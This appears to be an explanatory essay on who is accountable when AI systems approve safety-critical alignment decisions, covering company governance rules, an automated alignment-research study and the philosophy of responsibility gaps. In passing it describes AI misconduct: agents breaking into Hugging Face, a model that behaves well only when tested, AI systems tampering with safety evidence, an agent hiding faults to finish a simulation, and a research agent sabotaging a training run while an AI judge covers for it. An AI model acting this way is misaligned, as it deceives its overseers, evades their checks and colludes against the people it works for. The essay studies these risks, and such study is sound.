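# Accountability When AI Systems Approve Safety-Critical Alignment Decisions

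## What an acceptance decision is and who makes it now

AI alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend for it. Companies that build large AI models do this partly by training, for example by rewarding honest answers, and partly by testing how the model behaves afterwards. No company has a method that guarantees the result, so somebody has to decide that an alignment method works well enough to use, or that a new model is safe enough to train further, deploy or release. An acceptance decision is a binding decision of this kind.

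People make acceptance decisions today, but AI systems now do much of the research and checking that leads up to them, and companies may soon let the systems decide as well. Some writers argue that companies must not delegate the decision itself, because it can endanger a great many people, and those people are owed a decision-maker who can take the blame, answer questions and be punished. Others argue that the executives and directors who choose to delegate remain responsible. To judge between these views, one needs to know exactly what an acceptance decision involves and who makes it now.

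### Doing the work, reviewing it and accepting it

The definition of "aligned" is open to dispute. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, collects several definitions. One requires a system's goals to match human values or interests, including the developer's. Another, from a speech by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, begins with reliable human control. A model that did whatever its developer told it to would satisfy a definition based on control but could badly fail one based on everyone else's interests. Whoever accepts a model as aligned therefore also decides, in practice, which definition the company is using.

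When a researcher devises a new way of training models not to deceive, writing the code, building the data and running the experiments is alignment work. A colleague who reads the code, repeats the runs and looks for a flaw is reviewing it. Acceptance is the decision, by someone with authority, to train the company's next model this way, and only that decision commits the company. The head of research may refuse a method in which the reviewer found no flaw, or go ahead despite the reviewer's objections. In a small team one person might do all three, but they are still separate acts. A mistaken review leaves a bad opinion on file, but the method goes into a model only if someone accepts it.

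Pistillo and colleagues draw nearly the same lines. They use "handoff" to mean the gradual delegation of AI research and development to AI agents inside the companies. An agent is an AI system that carries out long tasks with software tools. They divide handoff into work execution, review and decision-making, and divide decision-making into direction-setting and authorization. Direction-setting means choosing which questions to investigate and which experiments to run. Authorization means making the final "go/no-go decision" on a step where a mistake could do serious damage or be hard to undo.

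Acceptance decisions are a kind of authorization. They include releasing a model, deploying it inside the company, loosening the oversight of AI agents, and building further on a particular saved version of a model. Most of these happen inside the company without an announcement. Authorization also includes decisions where the concern may be money rather than safety, such as approving a costly training run.

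Delegation has gone furthest in execution. By November 2026, according to Anthropic figures that Pistillo and colleagues cite, the company's Claude models wrote more than 90 per cent of the code added to its codebase. Claude also "led" 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a high-level request while people supervise, correct and approve. In review, AI monitors check the agents' actions first, and people see only a very small fraction of them. Decision-making has been delegated least. People still set the higher-level directions, and senior staff and committees still make the consequential go/no-go decisions.

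That last finding is about formal authority. Pistillo and colleagues base it on two company documents, Anthropic's policy of July 2026 and an OpenAI statement from September 2024, neither of which can show how much thought goes into an approval. The companies also don't promise that the arrangement will last. Pistillo and colleagues find it unclear which decisions the companies commit to leaving to humans however capable the agents become. In a securities filing of November 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was considering requiring human review and approval for "certain decisions", without naming them.

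The evidence is weaker for Apollo's forecast that companies may soon delegate authorization too. The clearest early sign is an Anthropic project in which AI agents designed every experiment and people did little except set the direction. This shows agents taking over research design, but not deciding whether a model is safe enough to use.

### Who holds the authority at each company

Acceptance decisions increasingly rest on a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Builders of aircraft and nuclear plants have long written them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, called them an aspiration and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI models as for aviation. OpenAI wanted structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run (training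 by reward) could continue, and it was still writing the framework.

Anthropic's equivalent is the Risk Report. Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) effective from 8 July, the company's own experts assess the risks and draft the report, and other staff criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether the development or deployment plans that depend on it may go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that can appoint directors, learn of the decision afterwards.

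The one exception is that the board and the Trust must approve the report themselves when the company's case relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that its models add relatively little to dangers that other companies' models create anyway. An outside review is required if the report covers a model past the policy's threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits information that a reasonable outside researcher would think important. The Trust can also demand an outside review at any time, though that review may stay private. The outside reviewers have no veto in either case.

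Risk Reports appear every three to six months, not with each new model. If Anthropic starts using a model internally between two reports, the next report has to explain how the company made that decision and whether it still looks reasonable. The policy is voluntary, and the company can change it with the board's approval after consulting the Trust.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy for severe risks, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs. It can recommend approving deployment, running more tests or strengthening protections, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI Leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision.

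Those rules date from April 2025 and are changing. In May 2026, OpenAI still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). In July, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that by 18 August OpenAI was rewriting the framework.

A later account, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), keeps the same two bodies and describes three stages: research, use by employees and release to outsiders. A model needs a safety review to advance from one stage to the next. According to the document, the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the Safety and Security Committee, which now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The wording doesn't specify how often the group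 sees a determination before it takes effect.

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework left the judgement to corporate governance bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council. Google has since revised the framework.

In each of these schemes, people make the final decision. But Anthropic expects that, once models can automate research, AI systems might produce much of the analysis behind a risk assessment and might also be good at deceiving its readers. It recommends that developers at that point take seriously the possibility that AI systems have tampered with key evidence.

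### A case of limited AI approval

In one research setting, an AI system already has a small amount of approval authority. For *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a study published on Anthropic's alignment blog in August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner built AI agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, that try to repair alignment failures in small models. The ten failures included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals).

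Five agents worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. In every round an agent consulted a shared survey of the literature and a leaderboard of earlier attempts, picked a method, wrote a short paper describing it and submitted the code. A monitor, also running on Claude Opus 4.8, then read the code, and training could not begin without its approval. It checked three constraints:

1. The training data must not be a distillation of the agent's own outputs or those of any frontier model.
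2. The method must use no benchmark or evaluation data in any form.
3. The method must not use a larger model to generate data.

Another monitor compared the code with the short paper and rejected the method if the two differed materially or if the paper left out anything a reader would need to repeat the run. Approval covered only the exact code submitted, so any edit required a new approval. The scoring program did not score unapproved methods.

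All of these checks guard against cheating or careless reporting. None asks whether the trained model is safe. As far as anything in the study answered that question, benchmarks did, meaning standard tests with a fixed way of scoring. For each failure the agents tried to raise the score on three to five safety benchmarks, and the score on each was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

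closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

The baseline is the untrained model's score and the optimum is a perfect score. Chen and colleagues combined the fractions by their geometric mean, which scores uneven methods lower than an ordinary average would. A method that closes 0.9 of the gap on one benchmark and 0.1 on another has an ordinary average of 0.5 but a geometric mean of 0.3, and a method that fails to improve on one of the benchmarks scores zero overall. A clear loss on any of three general tests of knowledge, arithmetic and instruction-following disqualified a method. Chen and colleagues also tested whether the improvement carried over to another safety benchmark that the agents didn't know about.

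The best-scoring method beat the untrained model on that hidden benchmark for all ten failures. Experienced human researchers had contributed ideas for seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison favours the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing a result and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. In separate runs, starting the agents from a human idea made no clear difference.

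People still defined success. They chose the failures, the models to repair, the benchmarks, the scoring rule, the training budget and the constraints that the monitor enforced. Chen and colleagues propose a similar division of labour, in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods and people refine what the agents find.

The target models in the main experiments had about 2 to 7 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier system, and each training run took about half an hour on a single chip. A wrong approval would have wasted that half hour and put a misleading entry on a leaderboard. The monitor applied human-written rules to code it could read in full.

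The study also chose its problems because they were measurable. It argued that they were comparatively safe to automate because a benchmark, not a fallible person, decides whether a repair works. No benchmark does that job for a frontier model. Pistillo and colleagues point to standard alignment evaluations that recently failed to distinguish production models from models that researchers had trained to be misaligned. Somebody has to judge whether the evidence is good enough, which the code monitor never had to do.

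### Accountability and the kinds of responsibility

Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defined accountability in 2007 as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor has a duty to give an account that explains and justifies its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This is narrower than the everyday sense, in which "accountable" can mean little more than "conscientious".

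Under Anthropic's rules, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer are the actors, and the Risk Report is their account. The board is a forum that can impose real consequences, since boards can generally dismiss a chief executive. Outside reviewers are a weaker forum because they can only read the report, ask follow-up questions and publish their disagreement. Bovens would still count them as a forum, because he treats bad publicity as a consequence, along with fines and dismissal. Courts and regulators are also forums wherever the law gives them some authority over AI developers.

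Accountability differs from blame, because a forum can call an actor to account and conclude that the actor did nothing wrong. The word "responsible" covers several different things. Suppose a lorry's brakes fail and it hits a cyclist. The driver is causally responsible because his driving helped bring about the injury, though he had no way of knowing about the brakes. The mechanic who signed the inspection sheet without looking at the brakes is culpable, meaning that it is fair to blame him, because he had control over the inspection and knew what it was for. The haulage firm is liable if the law makes it pay the cyclist, which may happen even if its directors took every reasonable care. The transport manager is answerable, meaning that others can properly demand that she explain how the firm let an unchecked lorry on to the road, whether or not she turns out to be at fault.

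In a small firm, one person might carry all four. In a large company, they usually fall on different people, and some can fall on the company itself. So the claim that "nobody is responsible" for an AI system's decision could be true if it means that nobody is culpable, but false if it means that nobody is liable.

### One safety case under three arrangements

Suppose a company has trained a successor to its best model and wants to use it internally to help build the model after it. AI agents have written most of the safety case, which rests largely on alignment tests that the successor passed. An AI reviewer has read the whole case, rerun part of the evidence and recommended acceptance.

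The case has a flaw that nobody has noticed. In some of the tests, the successor recognised that it was being tested and behaved better than it otherwise would have. Pistillo and colleagues note that models are increasingly able to do this. In what follows, the evidence, the recommendation and the flaw stay the same, and only the route to acceptance changes.

Under **examined human approval**, the company's safety officer studies the case before she decides. She reads the argument and the tests behind it, questions the researchers, asks them to rerun one experiment under different conditions, and compares her own view with the reviewer's before she signs. She may well miss the flaw, but the judgement is hers, she could have refused, and she can later explain what persuaded her.

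Under **nominal human approval**, the same officer receives the same file on a day when she has a dozen others. She sees that the AI reviewer recommends acceptance and signs without examining the case. The record looks the same as after an examined approval, with the same name, date and authority, but the AI reviewer has in effect made the decision. This makes the officer a delegator, a person who gives an AI system the authority to make or effectively settle an acceptance decision, even though no policy told her to. Her superiors may be delegators too, if they gave her more files than she could have read. The published rules of Anthropic and OpenAI have people give the final approval, but readers cannot tell from the rules alone whether that approval is examined or nominal.

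Under **AI approval**, no person signs the acceptance. Some months earlier, the board adopted a policy that lets the company put a new model to work internally once the reviewer accepts its safety case, provided that the case covers a list of required topics. The reviewer accepts, the successor starts work that night, and the safety officer finds a notice in the morning. The directors who voted for the policy are the delegators. They chose the reviewer, the list of topics and the kinds of model the policy would cover, but they have never seen this safety case. They are in a similar position to the people who wrote the three constraints for the code monitor, but that monitor only had to check whether a method broke a rule. The company's reviewer has to decide whether an argument for safety is good enough, and if it is wrong, a model that behaves well mainly when tested will help to build the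 next one.

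## The argument that AI approval leaves nobody responsible

Suppose the AI reviewer accepts the successor model under the board's policy despite the flaw in the safety case. The successor corrupts the training of the next model, the company releases that model, and it injures people. An investigator looking for someone to blame would find directors who never saw the safety case, a safety officer who learned of the acceptance the next morning, and researchers who trusted their tests in good faith. The reviewer made the decision, but there seems little point in blaming software.

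This looks like a responsibility gap, where it seems someone should bear responsibility for a harm but nobody meets the conditions for it. Philosophers have argued since 2004 about whether such gaps exist. Most of their examples involve weapons and self-driving cars, so it isn't immediately clear how far their arguments apply to a company deciding whether a model is safe enough to use.

### Matthias's argument

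Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) begins with how people assign responsibility for ordinary machines, which is to whoever had control. A manual describes what a machine will do, so an operator who follows it can predict and control the machine, and she is responsible for the results. The same goes for objects too simple to need a manual. A man who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody expects candles to explode.

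In some accidents nobody had enough control to be held responsible. Matthias imagines a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars with radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive. During a sandstorm the vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody is responsible, and society bears the loss. Matthias presents this as normal practice, not as a problem.

Matthias then changes the example to a vehicle that steers itself and learns from experience which terrain is easy to cross. If this vehicle falls into a hole, the operator has not steered it there, and the programmer can fairly reply that the algorithm was sound and that the vehicle acted on data it collected after landing. He finds the same difficulty with a lift that learns traffic patterns and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and with a robot dog that learns that galloping saves battery power and then runs into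 a child.

His argument has six steps:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and had enough control to choose a different course.
2. Some learning machines act on information that they picked up for themselves and that their makers cannot read or check.
3. The makers and operators of these machines therefore cannot predict or prevent some of what the machines do.
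4. So it would be unjust to hold the makers and operators responsible for those actions.
5. The machine cannot be responsible in their place.
6. So nobody is responsible for those actions.

Most of the paper defends the claim that makers lose control, by showing how much control each programming technique leaves them. A conventional programmer writes every line and can find and fix every error. The trainer of a neural network can test it, but can't see what it has learned or, more worryingly, what it has failed to learn. If the machine keeps learning by trial and error while in use, the designer has to permit errors, because the machine can't improve without them. With genetic programming, in which simulated evolution produces the software, the machine in effect programs itself. Large AI models are neural networks, so Matthias's point that trainers can't see what a network has learned applies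 to both the successor and its reviewer.

Matthias never argues that the machine cannot be responsible. He sets aside whether machines are really intelligent because he takes the gap to concern the human side of the relationship. He also says little about why the self-steering vehicle leaves a gap when the radio-controlled one left only a loss. Da Silva (2024) answers this in *Responsibility Gaps*, a survey of the debate, by defining a gap as a mismatch between the amount of responsibility that leading theories let us assign and the amount that robust intuitions demand. If a storm destroys a house after everyone has taken reasonable precautions, the owner may want someone to blame, but nobody in the debate thinks she is entitled to that. Anyone who claims that AI approval creates a gap therefore has to show that the harm from a wrongly accepted model, unlike storm damage, calls for someone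 to be held responsible.

Matthias did not think society could give up learning machines, because simpler ones cannot handle tasks such as automated medical diagnosis or traffic control. He concluded that moral practice and legislation had to find a way to address the gap. Nearly 20 years later, The Irish Times (2023) reported his view that closing the gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple, and rich people who can afford to ignore the rules. That sounds like a remedy for people escaping responsibility they have, which is a different problem from nobody being responsible.

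### Killer robots and the wish to punish

The philosopher Robert Sparrow applied the argument to autonomous weapons in a 2007 paper, "Killer Robots". Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* (2024), report that he asks who could be blamed if a weapon that chooses its own targets kills people it should have spared. He rules out the programmers because the weapon learns from its surroundings, and they could neither control nor predict what it would do. He rules out the commander because her orders no longer determine which targets the weapon selects. He also rules out the weapon, because he thinks a machine could be responsible only if it had inner states as complex as a human being's and could express them in a way that made the same moral demands on us as another person does.

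In AI approval, the engineers who built the reviewer correspond to the programmers, the directors to the commander, and the reviewer to the weapon. The reviewer is easy to rule out as the responsible party. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter published by Cambridge University Press, argues that it makes no sense to hold something responsible if people's reactions cannot affect it mentally or physically. Feeling the effects would not be enough either, since a dog can feel pain but nobody holds it responsible for knocking over a vase. The reviewer doesn't qualify now, though the chapter leaves open whether machines might one day qualify.

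Matthias and Sparrow draw opposite practical conclusions. According to Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, Sparrow thinks we should not use autonomous weapons. Gogoshin (2024) attributes to him the claim that responsibility gaps make morality and legality in war impossible when armies use lethal autonomous weapons. Sparrow's version is the better model for an objection to AI approval, because a company can avoid delegating an acceptance decision to an AI much more easily than society can give up every learning machine.

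In 2016, John Danaher cited psychological research suggesting that people are innately inclined to retribution. He used the term "retribution gap" for cases where people want to punish someone for a harm but no suitable target exists. If the next model injured people, their families might demand punishment. If the directors and engineers all had good excuses, there would be no suitable target, and the families may instead seek to punish the safety officer because her job title makes her look like the person in charge.

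Danaher's gap differs from Matthias's because, as Oimann and Tollon point out, people could still feel unsatisfied after a philosopher had worked out who was responsible. A wish to punish also doesn't show that anyone deserves punishment. Steven Kraaijeveld made this objection to Danaher, arguing that retributive intuitions are a poor guide to who deserves blame. Danaher's claim therefore works better as a prediction about the aftermath of a bad acceptance than as proof that nobody is responsible.

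### Four gaps in the successor's approval

Matthias wrote about culpability, but other kinds of responsibility may also be missing. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, criticise him for "fatalism", the idea that the gap is new and nothing can be done about it. They describe four gaps, each with its own causes, and the successor's acceptance can be checked for all of them.

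A culpability gap exists when something goes wrong and everyone involved has a legitimate excuse. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a crash involving an automated car. The driver, the car maker, its software suppliers, the other drivers whose data trained the system and several public agencies have all contributed, and the system's behaviour is hard to predict or explain. A long chain of contributors can produce this gap without AI, as it long has in large companies and bureaucracies. AI approval also involves a long chain, from the agents that wrote the safety case to the directors who chose the reviewer, and each person in it can point to something that someone or something else controlled.

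It doesn't follow that nobody was culpable. In March 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized and nearly 200 people drowned. Da Silva takes the example from the philosopher Philip Pettit and includes it among the prominent cases of a responsibility gap, because the official inquiry found the company extremely sloppy but the courts found no individual seriously enough at fault. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues instead that several people were responsible, and that the difficulty was working out how much blame each deserved. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the designers had also made mistakes. If a bad acceptance resulted from similar sloppy work by several people, the chapter's interpretation would seem the better one, since each of them would be partly at fault.

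Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use "moral accountability" for the ordinary expectation that people can explain their actions when asked. A doctor who passes on a diagnosis from an opaque program may be unable to give her patient the reasons for it. Other causes of this inability include complicated chains of decisions, commercial secrecy, and workplaces that give people no occasion to explain themselves. After the successor model is accepted, the safety officer can show a colleague the reviewer's report, but she cannot say what persuaded her that the model was safe, because she never considered the question. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci are especially concerned about engineers who can no longer discuss the purpose of their work with one another. Engineers who have never formed a view of why the successor is safe would have little to discuss.

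Public accountability is the duty of politicians and officials to explain their decisions to a forum. Automation in government creates a gap in this accountability when officials who used to meet citizens and exercise discretion are replaced by programmers and data analysts, often at private contractors, whom the public cannot question. Virginia Eubanks has described contractors who could not or would not explain mistakes in the software that some American states used to allocate welfare benefits. The successor's developer is a private company, so the company's decision falls outside the definition. The decision would come closer to it if a government relied on the company's acceptance instead of making its own assessment. Some would say that endangering the public is enough to create a public duty, but that claim needs a separate argument about legitimacy.

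The fourth gap is in active responsibility, which means looking ahead and preventing harm. People may fail at it because they don't realise that it is their job or because they lack the skill or will to do it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe a manager who believes that reducing her product's bad effects is not her job, and soldiers who know the law of war but have too little training with a new weapon, or cannot resist pressure to misuse it. AI approval makes both failures more likely. Once the policy gives the reviewer the job of finding flaws, a researcher with a vague doubt about the tests may assume that the reviewer has dealt with it. The safety officer may also lose the skill to judge a safety case if she no longer reads any.

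Da Silva objects to calling all four "responsibility gaps" because they have different causes, and fixing one may not fix another. For example, a rule requiring AI systems to be explainable might improve public accountability but still leave nobody to blame. The objection is partly about labels, but it also matters in practice. If the company installed a reviewer that gave clear and truthful reasons, the safety officer could explain the acceptance to her colleagues, but it might still be unfair to blame anyone for it.

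### From the battlefield to a scheduled decision

Weapons and learning lifts act in circumstances that their makers never saw. An acceptance decision is much more predictable, because the company knows which model is under review, roughly when the reviewer will decide and what evidence it will read. The company also knows that a wrong acceptance could be very dangerous. The reviewer runs on the company's computers, and nothing forces the company to act on its answer at once.

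The premise that the people involved could not have prevented the harm is much weaker here, because they could have had a person check the AI's decision. Matthias considers that remedy for a program that diagnoses lung cancer from microscope images, but rejects it because the program is meant for places without an experienced pathologist. An AI company has safety researchers who could do the check. People also still make acceptance decisions themselves, so the company could have left those decisions with them.

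The premise may become true later. Matthias also considers supervision impossible when a machine knows more than its supervisor or works too fast to follow. If safety cases became so long and technical that no human could assess one in the time available, the company's researchers would be no better able to supervise the AI than a village without a pathologist. How much this would excuse the company would depend on whether it could have slowed down.

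Foresight is harder to settle, because the argument doesn't specify how much foresight a person needs to be responsible. The directors could not have foreseen this particular flaw in the safety case. But the mechanic who signs inspection sheets without looking at the brakes can't foresee which lorry will crash, and he is still culpable because he knows that brakes fail. The directors likewise knew that the reviewer might accept an unsafe model.

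Matthias anticipates part of this reply. He writes that even if 97 per cent of lifts work almost perfectly, that doesn't guarantee that a given lift won't make a mistake, so the statistic doesn't settle who is responsible. He is right that nobody can predict the individual mistake from it, but the people who install the lifts can learn from it what risk they are running, and knowingly risking other people's lives is a large part of what we blame people for. Matthias concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning lifts without a proper warning, but he sets this aside as "a different point", although it is close to the main point for a board that adopts an acceptance policy.

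The argument from opacity survives. Unlike a lift, the reviewer can write out its reasons, but the directors can't be sure that those reasons produced the decision. They can test the reviewer before they trust it, but those tests could mislead them, just as tests of the successor did. So they may know that the reviewer will sometimes be wrong without knowing how often or about what. The less they can find out about a risk, the harder it is to say that they should have foreseen it, although knowing so little might itself be a reason not to delegate.

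A culpability gap is therefore possible, but in fewer cases than Sparrow's argument suggests. He supports his conclusion by observing that a human who did what the weapon did would face war crimes charges. Johannes Himmelreich, who doubts that autonomous weapons create gaps, uses the same comparison to define them. On his definition, a gap exists if a machine with no grasp of moral reasons does something, nobody is responsible for it, and a person who did the same thing would have been responsible.

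Under Himmelreich's definition, only some of an AI reviewer's mistakes leave a culpability gap. If the reviewer misses a flaw that a careful safety officer could also have missed, there is no gap, because nobody would blame the officer for missing it. The result is different if the reviewer passes over a warning that any competent officer would have acted on. An officer who ignored the warning would be culpable, but the AI reviewer isn't, and neither are the directors if they tested the reviewer thoroughly and had no reason to expect such a lapse. If the definition is sound, this is a real culpability gap.

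The loss of moral accountability is wider, because it occurs even when nobody was at fault. If the safety officer makes an honest mistake, she can still explain what convinced her, and the people she put at risk can judge whether her reasons were good. When an AI approved the decision, nobody can give that explanation.

### Whether "responsibility gap" is the right concept

Oimann and Tollon call much of the debate "old wine in new bottles" because they think it repeats a disagreement that goes back to P. F. Strawson's paper "Freedom and Resentment" (1962). Before Strawson, philosophers commonly assumed that facts about a person, such as whether she could have acted otherwise, settled whether she was responsible, and that blaming her was appropriate only if she was. Strawson argued instead that being responsible depends on our practices of holding one another responsible, through attitudes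 such as resentment and gratitude.

Oimann and Tollon examined the language of seven authors to see whether each treated being responsible, or our practices of holding people responsible, as more basic. The two who argued for responsibility gaps, Sparrow and Heather Roff, took being responsible as basic and asked whether anyone had enough autonomy, control or knowledge. The two who started from our practices, Daniel Tigard and Mark Coeckelbergh, denied that there was a gap. Seven authors is a small sample, and Oimann and Tollon acknowledge that other explanations of these authors' views are possible.

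If they are right, the case against AI approval rests on an assumption that its supporters seldom defend. Suppose the board publicly promises to answer for every acceptance the reviewer makes. Someone who thinks control comes first would say that the promise may make the directors legally liable but cannot make them culpable for something they couldn't foresee. A follower of Strawson would say that a settled practice of blaming boards in these cases might be what makes them responsible. The blame would still have to be fitting, since young children would not become responsible just because most people started blaming them.

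None of this refutes the argument. Oimann and Tollon take no position on whether gaps exist, and a problem can be old and still unsolved. Part of it may also be new. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that bureaucracies had culpability gaps first, but they think machine learning adds a new kind of opacity. *Uncovering the gap* (Llorca Albareda, 2025) tries to identify what distinguishes the gap in AI from those in other areas of applied ethics. Oimann and Tollon want philosophers to study particular systems and settings instead of discussing weapons and cars in general terms. An acceptance decision, with its schedule and paperwork, is a good example of how much the setting matters.

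Veluwenkamp and Hindriks go further and argue that responsibility gaps cannot exist. They define a gap as a case in which an artificial agent does something for which blame is fitting, but no human being can be blamed. They reason that if blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone, and that there can be a reason to do something only if it is possible to do it. So whenever blame is fitting, someone can be blamed, and the definition contradicts itself.

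The argument is valid against that definition, but Da Silva instead compares what our theories allow with what our intuitions demand, and we can want to assign more blame than a sound theory permits without contradiction. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks accept that other conceptions of a gap may be useful. Still, their argument is a challenge for anyone who relies on intuition. If we still want to blame someone after checking that nobody deserves it, that demand begins to look like the frustrated wish to punish that Danaher describes.

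They also argue that belief in responsibility gaps comes from forgetting that a bad outcome may be nobody's fault and from overlooking indirect blame. A drunk driver may be unable to control his car when he crashes, but he is still to blame because he got in drunk. Similarly, designers, manufacturers and regulators may be to blame for what a machine does far away from them. The claim that delegators fill the gap in AI approval also relies on indirect blame.

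They call Sparrow's comparison with a human soldier an "anthropomorphic mistake", because a machine that can't respond to moral reasons is more like a young child, and nobody thinks responsibility has vanished when we decline to blame a child. This would also count against Himmelreich's definition, and so against the claim that the reviewer's careless mistake leaves a responsibility gap. But the reviewer has taken over a competent adult's job, which is a reason to compare it with a competent adult. If a company let a child accept safety cases, we wouldn't blame the child, but we would ask who gave the child the job.

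In *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, Veluwenkamp (2025) proposes replacing the concept of a responsibility gap with two others. An epistemic responsibility gap is a difficulty in identifying who is to blame, and a control misalignment is a fault in how control is distributed. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* describes something close to the first but says it is not a responsibility gap. In the chapter's example, someone drops chewing gum on the pavement and leaves before you step in it. That person is responsible even though you can't find him, whereas in a true responsibility gap nobody would be responsible.

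Under Veluwenkamp's proposal, the claim that AI approval leaves nobody responsible becomes the weaker claim that we may be unable to tell who is responsible. A company could reduce that uncertainty a good deal by recording who chose the reviewer, who wrote the list of required topics and who saw the test results. Some uncertainty about blame would remain, because the records would not show why the reviewer accepted the case. The question of control would also remain, because a complete record of who did what doesn't show that the right people were able to stop the successor.

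In *The risks of autonomous machines*, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) introduced an approach that focuses mainly on control, and they developed it in their 2024 article. An agent has a control gap if its actual control falls short of the moral control it should have or imitate. Moral control is the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. In practice, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp identify a control gap by its risk. A drunk driver exposes others to an unacceptable risk, while a sober driver who crashes because the sun is in her eyes does not, however terrible the crash. The limit on acceptable risk may be stricter for machines. Critics had read the account as permitting any machine that makes fewer mistakes than people do, and Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reply that they are not committed to this.

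A control gap can exist before any accident. If the reviewer cannot spot a model that behaves well only in tests, the gap is there from the day the board adopts its policy, even if every model the reviewer accepts happens to be harmless. The people who build machines and put them to use have a duty to close such gaps. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks suggest four ways:

- making the machine a genuine moral agent, which nobody can do at present;
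- giving human operators enough understanding and influence to correct its decisions;
- adding technical barriers, which for the successor might mean restricting its access to the next model's training;
- restricting where and how people may use the machine, which might mean that the reviewer may not accept the most capable models.

If this approach is right, AI approval is wrong when it exposes people to more risk than is acceptable, not simply because it leaves nobody to blame, and a company could in principle make it safe enough. Something is still missing for the people who get hurt anyway, since knowing that the risk was acceptable may not help them much. *Reactive Attitudes and AI-Agents*, an article on responsibility and control gaps, looks at how the victims of such harms can make sense of what happened to them, and gives an important role to attitudes like resentment.

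A further difficulty is specific to acceptance decisions. To decide whether the reviewer has a control gap, someone has to judge whether its risk of accepting an unsafe model is low enough, which is the same kind of judgement the company wants to delegate. The company could have another AI system assess the reviewer, but then someone would have to decide whether that system was good enough. Somebody therefore still has to decide whether the reviewer is fit to read safety cases, even if the directors stop reading them.

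## The argument that an approver must be able to answer and be punished

One argument for keeping a human approver is that the approver should be someone who can be punished, because the prospect of punishment makes for better approvals. A safety officer who expects to have to explain her approval, and to suffer for a careless one, has a reason to read the safety case properly that an AI reviewer lacks. Unlike arguments about responsibility gaps, which concern who is to blame after a harm, this one would still matter even if philosophers agreed that somebody was always to blame for an AI reviewer's mistakes.

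### Why an AI reviewer has nothing to lose

DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, makes this argument about AI agents that help run scientific computers. In his main example, an agent has to rescue a physics simulation that keeps failing. It could get the run to finish by loosening the solver's error tolerance, or by dropping a diagnostic that checks whether quantities such as energy stay constant, but either shortcut may hide evidence that the physics is wrong. A scientist tempted by the same shortcut knows that her institution may find out and that her career may suffer. The agent has no career to lose, and although DeBardeleben agrees that retraining it, taking away its tools or shutting it down is useful, these measures give it nothing to fear when it chooses.

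He calls the mismatch "accountability asymmetry". When a person misuses delegated authority, the consequences can fall on that person, but when an AI system does so, they fall on the people and organisations around it. He doesn't assume that people are more reliable than machines, and he takes no position on whether AI systems are conscious. Better foresight doesn't remove the problem, because an agent whose task rewards finishing the run may loosen a tolerance even when it predicts that doing so will hide a fault.

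DeBardeleben separates four things that people often conflate when they discuss trust in AI. Alignment shapes the reviewer's behaviour, for example by training it to be thorough. Accountability acts on a human, such as the safety officer, whose future depends on what she decides now. Liability gives the company a reason to prevent harm, but it affects the reviewer only through how the company chooses to use it. Structural trust is his term for an arrangement that limits what a system can do and lets others review and reverse its actions, for example by keeping the successor away from the next model's training until someone has checked the reviewer's decision. One of these can be present without another. A company may be fully liable for the reviewer's mistake even though nothing deterred the reviewer from making it.

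DeBardeleben argues that liability isn't enough, because a rule about who pays after a failure doesn't prevent the failure, so the company has to turn its liability into controls that work before the agent acts. Some people would say that liability is enough, because we hold an autopilot's manufacturer and operator responsible rather than the autopilot. DeBardeleben thinks this is partly right, and he doesn't want to shift blame from the company to the model.

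DeBardeleben's main proposed control is that the process proposing an action shouldn't be its only approver and auditor. For sensitive actions, he recommends approval by a human or an independent system. So a company could accept his whole argument and still let an AI reviewer approve the successor, provided the reviewer was independent enough of the agents that wrote the safety case. He warns that this independence is hard to get. In one set of simulated experiments at Anthropic, a research agent sabotaged a training run that it opposed, and an AI judge declined to report the sabotage because it shared the objection.

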